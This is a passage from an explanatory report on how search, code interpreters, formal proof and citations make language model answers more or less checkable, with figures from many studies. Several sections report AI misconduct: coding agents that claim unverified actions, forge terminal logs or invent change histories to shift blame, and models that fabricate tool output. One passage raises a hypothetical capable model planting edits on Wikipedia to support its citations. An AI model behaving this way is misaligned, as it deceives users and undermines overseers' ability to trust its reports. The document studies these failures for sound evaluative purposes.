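Answerable questions raise a similar problem when the retrieved text is on the right subject but lacks the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if a reader could construct a plausible answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify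 whether the text retrieved for each question was sufficient, and it was 93% accurate on 115 examples that people had labelled.

When the retrieved text was insufficient, the models often fabricated an answer instead of abstaining, especially if the question required several facts. Retrieval also reduced abstention, from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this drop is an improvement, because retrieval also increased the number of correct answers. The models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, sometimes by combining a fragment of it with what they had learned in training and sometimes by guessing. A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose those correct answers.

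Current chatbots still answer from pages that are related to the question but give different facts. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes the February 2026 test on BBC news, in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's stories. The best got more than 93% right. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find relevant text and 32.7% from using a related source with different facts. One chatbot was asked for India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi service had given as 7%. It found an English industry site with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%.

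The researchers also altered one detail in some questions to create a false premise. Accuracy for four of the models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Search alone does not explain the drop, because Grok 4's searches often found the correct facts despite the false premise. Grok 4 did best on these questions even though it flagged fewer of the false premises than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Displacing what the model already knew

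*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often outdated documents turn right answers into wrong ones. The researchers collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. They took the questions that a model answered correctly from memory, added one genuine but outdated document, and asked again.

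A Llama model lost 30% of its right answers and a Qwen model lost 37% when the prompt didn't tell them to trust the retrieved document. The losses rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge. The higher rates partly reflect that instruction, so the lower ones are a better guide to the document's effect, although they are based on only 53 and 51 questions. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without retrieval, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues do not state in their main text which instruction GPT-5.5 received, so its result can't be compared with either pair of rates.

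The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, which suggests that they follow whatever document they are given. Every question in the main test came with an outdated document, so its rates describe what happens after a bad retrieval, not how often one occurs.

A false document can make a model decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave models sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database, after changing the fact that answered the question. Of the questions Llama-3.1-8B could answer from memory, it answered only 12.0% correctly after reading the altered facts, answered about 20% wrongly, and abstained on most of the rest.

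In those two experiments the researchers chose the harmful text. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used real search results in *SealQA*, but wrote their questions so that a search would return conflicting or unhelpful pages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the larger set of 254 questions.

| | Without search | With search | How search worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 | Results added to the prompt |
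| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 | Results added to the prompt |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | Built-in search |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8 | 11.8 | Built-in search |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 16.9 | 60.2 | Built-in search |
| GPT-5, high effort | 37.8 | 63.8 | Built-in search |

DeepSeek-R1 lost half of its right answers. The losses were concentrated on subjects it already knew something about. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. When the researchers gave it only a page that contained or implied the answer, it got 49.2% right, so the misleading pages were more of a problem than the extra reading. GPT-4.1-mini got only five fewer questions right, which could easily be chance.

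The two GPT-4.1 rows suggest that the method of searching matters. The same model gained nothing when the researchers pasted Google results into its prompt, but gained 5.5 points when it used ChatGPT's own search. GPT-5's much larger gains fit this pattern, though Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and could not prevent it from finding them online. The questions are also unusually hard. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, so we can infer little about ordinary searches from these results.

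Search can make answers worse even when no page contains a false statement. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the true values from raw survey data, and the exact figures don't appear in published sources. A model that searches can therefore find only related figures, perhaps for another age group or threshold, and may rely on them too heavily.

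Four models answered matched questions with and without search, on up to 25 questions from each of four datasets. Search gave the closer estimate in only 39.8% of comparisons. It raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this was on 32 questions and was not statistically significant.

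The experiment is small, and Hobor and colleagues call it preliminary. They list six models in their methods section but report results for four. If search made no difference, a gap as large as Gemini Pro's would arise by chance 0.6% of the time, and one as large as Claude Sonnet's 1.7%. After a standard correction for testing four models, only Gemini Pro's result stays below the usual 5% threshold.

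Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that are already accurate and helps weaker ones. That fits Gemini Pro, but Claude Sonnet was not especially accurate without search. Its median error across all 400 questions, without search and at the same low reasoning effort, was 79.6% of the true value, against 70.6% for GPT-5.2. The safer conclusion is that search can make estimates worse when the exact figure isn't available.

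### Repeating false sources

The web also contains claims that were never true, some of which propagandists plant for chatbots to find. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks the leading chatbots about ten false claims in the news. Its researchers write three kinds of prompt, according to Euronews (2025): a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

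NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, saying that chatbots that used to decline or mention their training cutoff now draw on a polluted web and treat unreliable sites as credible.

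That may be part of the explanation, but the two audits are not a paired comparison. They used different false claims and different versions of the chatbots, and no chatbot answered the same prompts with search switched off. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that during the year developers gave chatbots access to the web and also updated them to respond to more prompts. The second change would lead chatbots to repeat more falsehoods even without web access.

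The results also vary greatly from month to month. The table shows percentages of responses from the August audits, NewsGuard's report for June 2025, and its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) for July.

| | Repeated the claim | Debunked it | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 51 | 31 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 60 | 12 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 65 | 0 |

Between July and August 2025, the share of false answers rose by 15 points, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the whole year. Chatbots did not suddenly gain web access that month, so the choice of claims is a more likely cause. Ten claims is a small sample, and some are much harder to check than others. In June, for example, the claim chatbots repeated most was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during the Iran-Israel war, a story that was developing quickly.

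Perplexity's decline also counts against NewsGuard's explanation. The Decoder reported that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, so gaining web access can't account for the change.

The debunking column also shows an improvement that the headline leaves out. A NewsGuard press release (2025) reports that a broader failure rate, which also counts declining to answer, fell from 49% to 35%, so chatbots debunked 51% of the claims in the first audit and 65% in the second. As in the invented example of accuracy and fabrication rising together, whether the chatbots improved overall depends on the penalty for a false answer. If a debunk earns one point and a repeated falsehood loses *L* points, the scores are 51 − 18*L* and 65 − 35*L*, which are equal at *L* ≈ 0.8. With a penalty of one point,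 the chatbots' score fell slightly, from 33 in 2024 to 30 in 2025.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of the false claims in NewsGuard's audit, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard audited the same chatbots again in May, but its public summary of that audit does not include an overall rate.

The US broadcaster NPR got more favourable results in a test it ran with NewsGuard, published in August 2026 as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. The six chatbots tested all had web access, and on average they debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot pointed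 out the false premise.

This is well above the 65% of August 2025, but it doesn't establish that chatbots improved. The test had no malicious prompts, which should make it easier, and NewsGuard had already measured a debunking rate of 75% in its July 2025 audit, which included such prompts.

The test is more useful for its comparison with ordinary search engines, which many people would use instead. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the narratives unchallenged less often than search engines failed, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narratives in most cases. Chatbots and summaries both use retrieved pages, so the difference between them must come partly from how each system selects and weighs those pages.

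The quality of the sources still mattered. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its unsuccessful answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Publishing a correction doesn't always prevent such errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it had written about them.

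### What the remedies recovered

The easiest way to restore abstention is a better prompt. Xie and colleagues added examples of appropriate abstention to the instructions for six models with search. Correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. Without search or the new prompt, the same models had averaged about 52% correct abstention and 60% accuracy. The prompt therefore raised abstention by far more than search had lowered it, and the models kept most of their gain in accuracy. A fairer test would also give the examples to the models without search, which might then abstain even more often. Adding ten artificial documents per question to the stored corpus, each indicating that the question had no answer, raised correct abstention only to 53.8%.

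Joren and colleagues added a second system that decides when to withhold a model's answer, without changing the model itself. It combines the model's stated confidence with a judgement of whether the retrieved text is sufficient. The share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10% among the questions the models still answered. Training models to say "I don't know" was less successful, because the trained models still fabricated answers more often than they abstained.

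Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) got better results from training with a different reward in *To Answer or to Abstain*. A search agent usually earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded abstaining, and gave more for it on questions the model seldom got right. They adjusted the reward during training if the model began to abstain too much or too little.

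On three sets of questions that require several facts, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Per hundred questions, the agent, a small model with 7 billion parameters, gave about two fewer right answers and about 16 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement unless wrong answers do almost no harm. Varying the reward for abstaining mattered most when the researchers trained the model without first showing it examples of searching. A fixed reward of just 0.05 points then led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions, compared with 24.6% under the varying reward.

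Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from outdated pages by ranking newer pages higher. When the dates were accurate, the share of right answers that outdated pages overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It fell very little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated pages up the ranking.

Models handled outdated documents much better when the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying than when it gave only the current date. In 50 cases, researchers showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. Changing the current date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also included the guidance's end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. However, someone has to know that the guidance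 has changed and record the date.

Pham Van and Tran address the more general problem of what to do when a document and the model's memory disagree. They score a method by its right answers minus its wrong ones, per hundred questions. Under any fixed rule, such as "follow the document", the expected score is

*f* × (score on right documents) + (1 − *f*) × (score on wrong documents)

where *f* is now the share of documents that are right. A rule that scores 70 on right documents and −65 on wrong ones, which is typical of the methods they tested that follow the text, falls below zero once more than about half of the documents are wrong. A rule that trusts memory avoids these losses but gives up much of the benefit of right documents. No fixed rule is best at every value of *f*.

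Their system therefore takes *f* as an input. The model first writes out its relevant knowledge several times, and a small network estimates how reliable each statement is, partly from how consistently it recurs. The system then uses *f* to weigh these statements against the document, and abstains if no answer is more than 50% likely to be right. It scored 45.3 overall with a Qwen model and 35.0 with a Llama model, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. It did not improve results on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge.

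Pham Van and Tran could supply the true value of *f* because they had mixed the right and wrong documents themselves. The operator of a real search tool would have to estimate *f*, which would be very different for settled chemistry than for a war that began last week.

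## What running code makes checkable in arithmetic and data analysis

A model that uses a code interpreter for arithmetic doesn't have to judge how far to trust a source, as it does when it searches, because the interpreter follows the program exactly. The model still has to understand the problem, decide what to calculate and write the program.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, illustrate the benefit with a problem that takes 50 additions. If a model writes out every step and gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right is

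0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Even a model that gets 99% of additions right has only a 61% chance of reaching the correct result after 50 additions, assuming that its mistakes are independent and never cancel out. To reach 99% overall, it would need about 99.98% accuracy per addition. With an interpreter, the model only has to write a short loop correctly, and the interpreter then repeats the addition 50 times without error.

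### How much programs improved accuracy

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's Codex model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the model either reasoning step by step in words or writing a Python program. It solved 65.6% of the problems in words and 72.0% with programs. The researchers then made a harder version, GSM-hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% in words and 61.2% with programs.

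Most of the drop in the written solutions' accuracy seems to come from arithmetic. In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers examined, the model's reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers. But the programs' accuracy also fell, by 10.8 points, even though an interpreter handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. That loss probably comes from worse programs or from the questions, since a random number can make a problem about eggs absurd.

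Writing programs with descriptive variable names appears to help a model reason as well as calculate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Codex scored 63.1% on GSM8K when it reasoned in words. Correcting the arithmetic in those written solutions with a calculator raised the score only to 65.4%, while writing programs raised it to 71.6%. The researchers attribute the calculator's small effect to the rigid way they had to apply it, which missed some calculations. When the programs used a, b and c instead of names such as sold_eggs, accuracy fell to 60.2%, lower than for reasoning in words.

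Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, reported a much larger gain on MATH, a set of competition problems. With GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python as it worked, they raised the best score from 53.9% to 84.3%. The 53.9% came from ordinary GPT-4 with a different prompting method, so this isn't a paired comparison. GPT-4 Code Interpreter scored 69.7% with no special instructions, 73.5% when asked to check its answers with more code, and 84.3% with a weighted vote over 16 solutions to each problem as well. Almost 11 of the 30 points therefore came with the voting, which takes about 16 times as much computation. In a cleaner test in the same paper, a prompt that allowed a single program scored 6.9 points higher than one that forbade code.

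The interpreter adds fewer points on word problems as models improve at arithmetic. On GSM8K, using programs raised GPT-4's score from 92.0% to 97.2%, a gain of 5.2 points, compared with 8.5 points for Codex. When OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that the model solved about 93% of that year's AIME, a US mathematics contest for strong school students, without tools and 99.5% with Python. Python added under seven points but removed more than nine-tenths of the errors. The AIME suits Python unusually well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can often try all the possibilities. With scores this close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer measure what Python adds to newer models.

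Data analysis still depends on code, because a model can't reliably total a million rows by predicting the next word. The remaining errors are in the programs. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables. The program used the wrong values in 47% of them, the wrong logic in 33% and both in 15%, and the other 5% were correct. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a test of coding agents on tasks with large amounts of data, found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, a newer model. Faulty analysis code caused 44% of the failures in a random sample, and failure to find the right data caused 33%.

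### When the program runs and the answer is wrong

Suppose the owner of four shops asks whether sales grew last year. One file contains 2024 sales and another contains 2025 sales, both in thousands of euros.

| Shop | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 |
| B | 80 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 65 |
| D | 40 | closed |
| Total | 280 | 260 |

The model writes two lines of Python:

```
both = last_year.merge(this_year, on="shop")
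change = both["sales_2025"].sum() / both["sales_2024"].sum() - 1
```

The first line matches the two files by shop and, by default, keeps only the shops that appear in both, which drops shop D. The result is 0.083, and the model's answer to the owner is that sales grew by 8.3%, when they actually fell by 7.1%, from 280 to 260.

The computation is correct, because 260 divided by 240, minus one, is 0.083. Anyone with the program and the files can rerun the analysis and get the same figure. The figure measures how sales changed at the shops that stayed open, which is a reasonable thing to ask but isn't what the owner asked. Running the program, however many times, wouldn't reveal this.

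A saved program makes the mistake easier to find, because a reader who knows Python can see the merge and count the shops before and after it. They couldn't do that with only the sentence "sales grew by 8.3%". Running the code also exposes some errors immediately. For example, an invented software package, which HALLUHARD counted as a failure in its programming questions, stops the program with an error message. A missing shop doesn't stop the program, and *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, lists other mistakes that can pass unnoticed in the same way, such as matching tables on the wrong column, grouping by the wrong category or ranking in the wrong direction.

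### How often data analysis agents make silent errors

Researchers call these mistakes silent errors. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the work of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and code. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 data analysis tasks. In 405 of those, or 38% of all tasks, it delivered a wrong but normal-looking result and reported no problem. One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. The program paired every row of one with every row of the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. In another, a merge lost a whole year of data, much as the merge above lost a shop. All these results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

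*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. One type of question was about the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. An answer counted as right only if the dataset, filters, form of the result, values and unit were all correct. The model attempted every question three times in each of four conditions.

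| What the model received | Programs that ran | Right answers, out of all attempts | Wrong answers, out of programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Question and a description of the dataset | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, with up to two retries and error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The same, with up to two retries and no messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

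Without the descriptions explaining the dataset's codes, the model selected the wrong slice of the data in 39 of 90 attempts, compared with four when it had them. Even in the best condition, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

Necula switched off Sonnet 5's extended reasoning, so the model might do better in ordinary use. Tests like this can also create errors. In an earlier version, the instructions didn't specify how to label rankings or units, and the model's score with error messages was 23.4 points lower. Many of the answers the grader rejected contained the right figures.

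These programs might also give different answers when rerun later, because they take their data from Eurostat's live database and Eurostat revises its figures. Necula therefore scored the answers against a stored copy of the data and confirmed that the live data still matched it. Reproducing an answer later requires the original data as well as the code.

Factory simulations have the same problem with silent errors. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), AI agents built models of production lines. In 216 attempts, an automatic check tested whether the model could be built and run, and it blocked none of them. Across the whole experiment, 30 models ran but answered the question wrongly. In half of these, the agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but didn't stop the operator, so the simulation counted the break as work and gave the operator's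 busy time as 94% instead of 88%. Further checks on the simulated line's behaviour flagged 16 of the 30 errors but missed those that came from misreading the specification.

### Why feedback from outside the model matters

Asking a model to review its own work is a poor way to correct its errors. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could fix some wrong answers, but it couldn't tell which ones were wrong, and without the key it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Developers have since trained models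 to check their reasoning before they answer, so newer models may not lose as much accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single model. GPT-4 Code Interpreter's score on MATH rose from 69.7% to 73.5% when it checked its answers with code, but fell to 69.3% when it checked them in words.

Running code can make a check more exact, and it can show the model what happened when its program ran. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested the second benefit in *CRITIC*. A model wrote a program, criticised it and revised it up to four times, either with or without the interpreter's output and error messages. On GSM8K, ChatGPT improved from 72.5% to 78.2% with this feedback and to 77.0% without it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 improved from 70.1% to 72.2% with it and fell to 68.3% without it.

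The researchers conclude that external feedback is crucial, but their results support this better for search than for code. Averaged over these two models and three sets of mathematics problems, revising with the interpreter's feedback scored just under two points higher than revising without it. In a parallel test on factual questions, feedback from a search engine added about 5.5 points. Search probably helped more because a search result can contradict a wrong answer, while an interpreter that prints 11 doesn't show that the answer should have been 12.

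Necula's two conditions with retries fit this explanation. In one, the model saw the error messages from its failed programs, and in the other, the software sent the original request again whenever a program failed. Both reached 76.7%. The interpreter was useful in both because it revealed that a program had failed, but the error messages brought no measurable further benefit. The test was small, so the true difference could be as much as 12 or 13 points in either direction. Many of the failures were trivial. When the model had a description but no retries, 21 attempts produced no valid result, and 15 of those broke a rule of the test by importing a standard Python module. In both retry conditions, the software did not retry programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, so silent errors remained.

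Agents can write tests for their own programs, but the same misunderstanding may affect both the program and the test. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features to software in stages and graded each stage with hidden tests. The agents had more trouble finding errors than fixing them. After a failed stage, they missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

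Repeating the task doesn't reliably expose a misunderstanding either. According to *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a coding agent that misreads a task tends to write nearly the same wrong fix on all five attempts. Different models also share some misreadings, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 often failed silently on the same tasks. Agreement between attempts is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Disagreement is more informative, and in the factory study it led the researchers to an error in a model that human experts had built and published.

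Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that gives an agent more specific feedback. It records what each operation does to the data and looks for conflicts. If a program filters a column for "United States" and the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the filter and returns the complete list of values. It also stopped the merge that would have produced 25 rows, and its records helped the agent find the missing year.

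RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 to 289. Among the results the agents delivered, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect that a merge has multiplied the rows, but it can't determine whether closed shops belong in the total without information about what the owner meant.

### Computer-checked proof

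Mathematical proof allows the strictest check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

Formal proof checking gives a much stronger guarantee than running ordinary code. A program can confirm that a claim holds for the first million whole numbers, but the claim may still fail for the next one. A formal proof covers every case. The proof checker's kernel also rejects any step that doesn't follow, so even an unreliable model can make thousands of failed attempts without getting a fabricated step accepted.

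The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are deliberate and convenient, but someone who forgets them can state a different theorem from the one they intended.

A careless definition can even make a theorem vacuous. Suppose a model tries to prove that every number with a certain property is even, but defines the property in a way that contradicts itself. No number has the property, so the statement has no counterexamples and is true. The proof takes a line or two, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

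Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms. This is far less work than checking a proof that may run to hundreds of pages. When Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the accuracy of the formal statements depended on the translators. The shop owner's question has no such formal version, nor do most questions in data analysis.

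### Reporting results that no tool returned

A program makes an answer checkable only if it has actually run. A language model can write convincing output without running anything, because program output is just text. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites four real conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of executing code. Users sometimes noticed such fabricated actions and objected, but other times did not challenge them.

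Coding agents that can run programs also make false reports. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), an analysis of incidents with coding assistants, counts 86 cases in which an assistant claimed without evidence to have done something, and another 53 in which it forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log. One agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame. These counts cover only known incidents, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

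A report can also mix real results with invented explanations. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session that September in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files but made up, in the same confident tone, what one of the researcher's programs did. This is a single anecdote, but it is a reason not to treat accurate numbers as evidence that the surrounding text is accurate.

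*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how often 13 mostly older models reported tool results without calling any tool. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The rate ranged from zero to 42.5% across models.

The test software was largely responsible. Gurram's software didn't make the model stop writing after a tool call, and it accepted a final answer written in the same output as the call. Some models kept writing and supplied the tool's result themselves. Software that stops the model after each call would prevent this, so the highest rates are weak evidence about well-built products.

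The study also found that graders can miss fabricated results. A simple word-matching score marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct. Gurram checked the same answers against the calls the model had made and the results the right calls would have returned, and found that only 5.6% were correct.

A tool call can mislead a model even when it actually runs. Gurram secretly changed one detail in each model's first call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. Wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, so the models often did not detect or correct the change. A panel of judge models that compared the answers with short task descriptions found a rise of only 2.5 points.

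Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that four recent strong models chose an incorrect or unavailable tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests when the researchers did not interfere. The rate rose to between 19.6% and 31.4% when the researchers replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under a different name.

Finally, a tool can respond without returning anything usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for each of 688 questions, such as what an account's balance was, and always returned an unusable result. With a typical business prompt, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest by the researchers' definition, meaning that the model either stated a value the result couldn't support or blamed an invented policy or limitation.

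Whether replies were dishonest depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled its failure. None were dishonest when it returned an error, but about 19% were when it reported success and returned missing, outdated or corrupted data. The rate was highest, at 45.3%, when a redaction notice hid the value. Some of the dishonest replies merely repeated the notice or the corrupted text as if it were the answer.

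Every call in the experiment failed, so the results don't indicate how often dishonest replies occur in practice. The researchers reduced the share of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

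## What citations let a reader verify

An answer that misstates what a model's tools returned can mislead a reader who sees only the answer. Citations let the reader check a claim against the page it supposedly came from. They protect the reader only if the source exists, supports the claim, and is trustworthy, and if someone checks it.

A citation can have some of these four properties and lack others. A link may lead nowhere, or to a real page that doesn't contain the claim. A page may support a claim that is false. A reader who never opens the page won't notice any of this. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also covers whether a source suits the reader's purpose. For example, a study of adults could fully support a claim about a drug dose and still be a poor guide to treating a child.

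Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's developers, saw citations partly as a way to help the people who train models. If those people can't tell whether an answer is true, they will sometimes reward false answers, and the model will keep giving them. WebGPT's quotations often let trainers check an answer without being experts. Hilton regarded this as practice for supervising future models that are smarter than the people checking them. He also said that a far more capable model might edit a Wikipedia page to support its claim and then cite it, which would mislead anyone who checked.

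### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.

Suppose a model writes five claims about the obscure chemist from Graz and cites four pages.

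| Claim | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Graz | A | The birthplace, Graz | Yes |
| Studied in Vienna and taught in Zurich | B and C | B covers Vienna, C covers Zurich | Yes, by B and C together |
| Patented a blue dye in 1911 | D | The patent, dated 1921 | No |
| The dye coloured postal uniforms | None | – | No |
| Died in 1950 | None | – | No |

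The two measures are

citation recall = 2 supported claims / 5 claims = 40%

citation precision = 3 supporting citations / 4 citations = 75%

Pages B and C each support only half of their claim, but both count towards precision because together they support all of it. Page D also supports part of its claim, but it doesn't count because the date remains wrong.

A model can raise either measure without finding better evidence. If it deleted the last two claims, recall would rise to 67%. If it attached dozens of pages to every claim, recall might rise further, but precision would fall sharply. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. The chemist may really have died in 1950, and page A may name the wrong town. Liu and colleagues stress that they measured whether a reader can verify a statement, not whether it is true.

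### What the audits found

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search products in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from real Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. Average citation recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. YouChat's recall of 11.1% lowered the average recall, while the other three products averaged 65%.

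The annotators still rated the answers about 4.5 out of 5 for both fluency and helpfulness. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest rating for helpfulness, and YouChat had the reverse. The correlation between precision and helpfulness is very strong, at −0.96, but it comes from only four products. Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlation is negative because some products copied sentences from their sources, which makes an answer likely to be supported by its citations but not necessarily relevant to the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

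Medical answers had similar problems two years later. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 questions. Their software, SourceCheckup, used language models to judge whether the source supported the statement in each of 58,000 pairs, and doctors' independent assessments supported its results. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported by their sources, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement.

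The last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half of GPT-4o's responses were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has reason to check the rest more carefully.

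Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested the more basic skill of identifying an excerpt's source in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

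The researchers marked the answers by hand and found more than 60% wrong overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signaled uncertainty only 15 times and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the tools couldn't be expected to identify every article, but they could have reported when they hadn't found one. The test measures whether a tool can identify and link to a source, not whether the source supports the claim it is cited for.

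### Deep research agents

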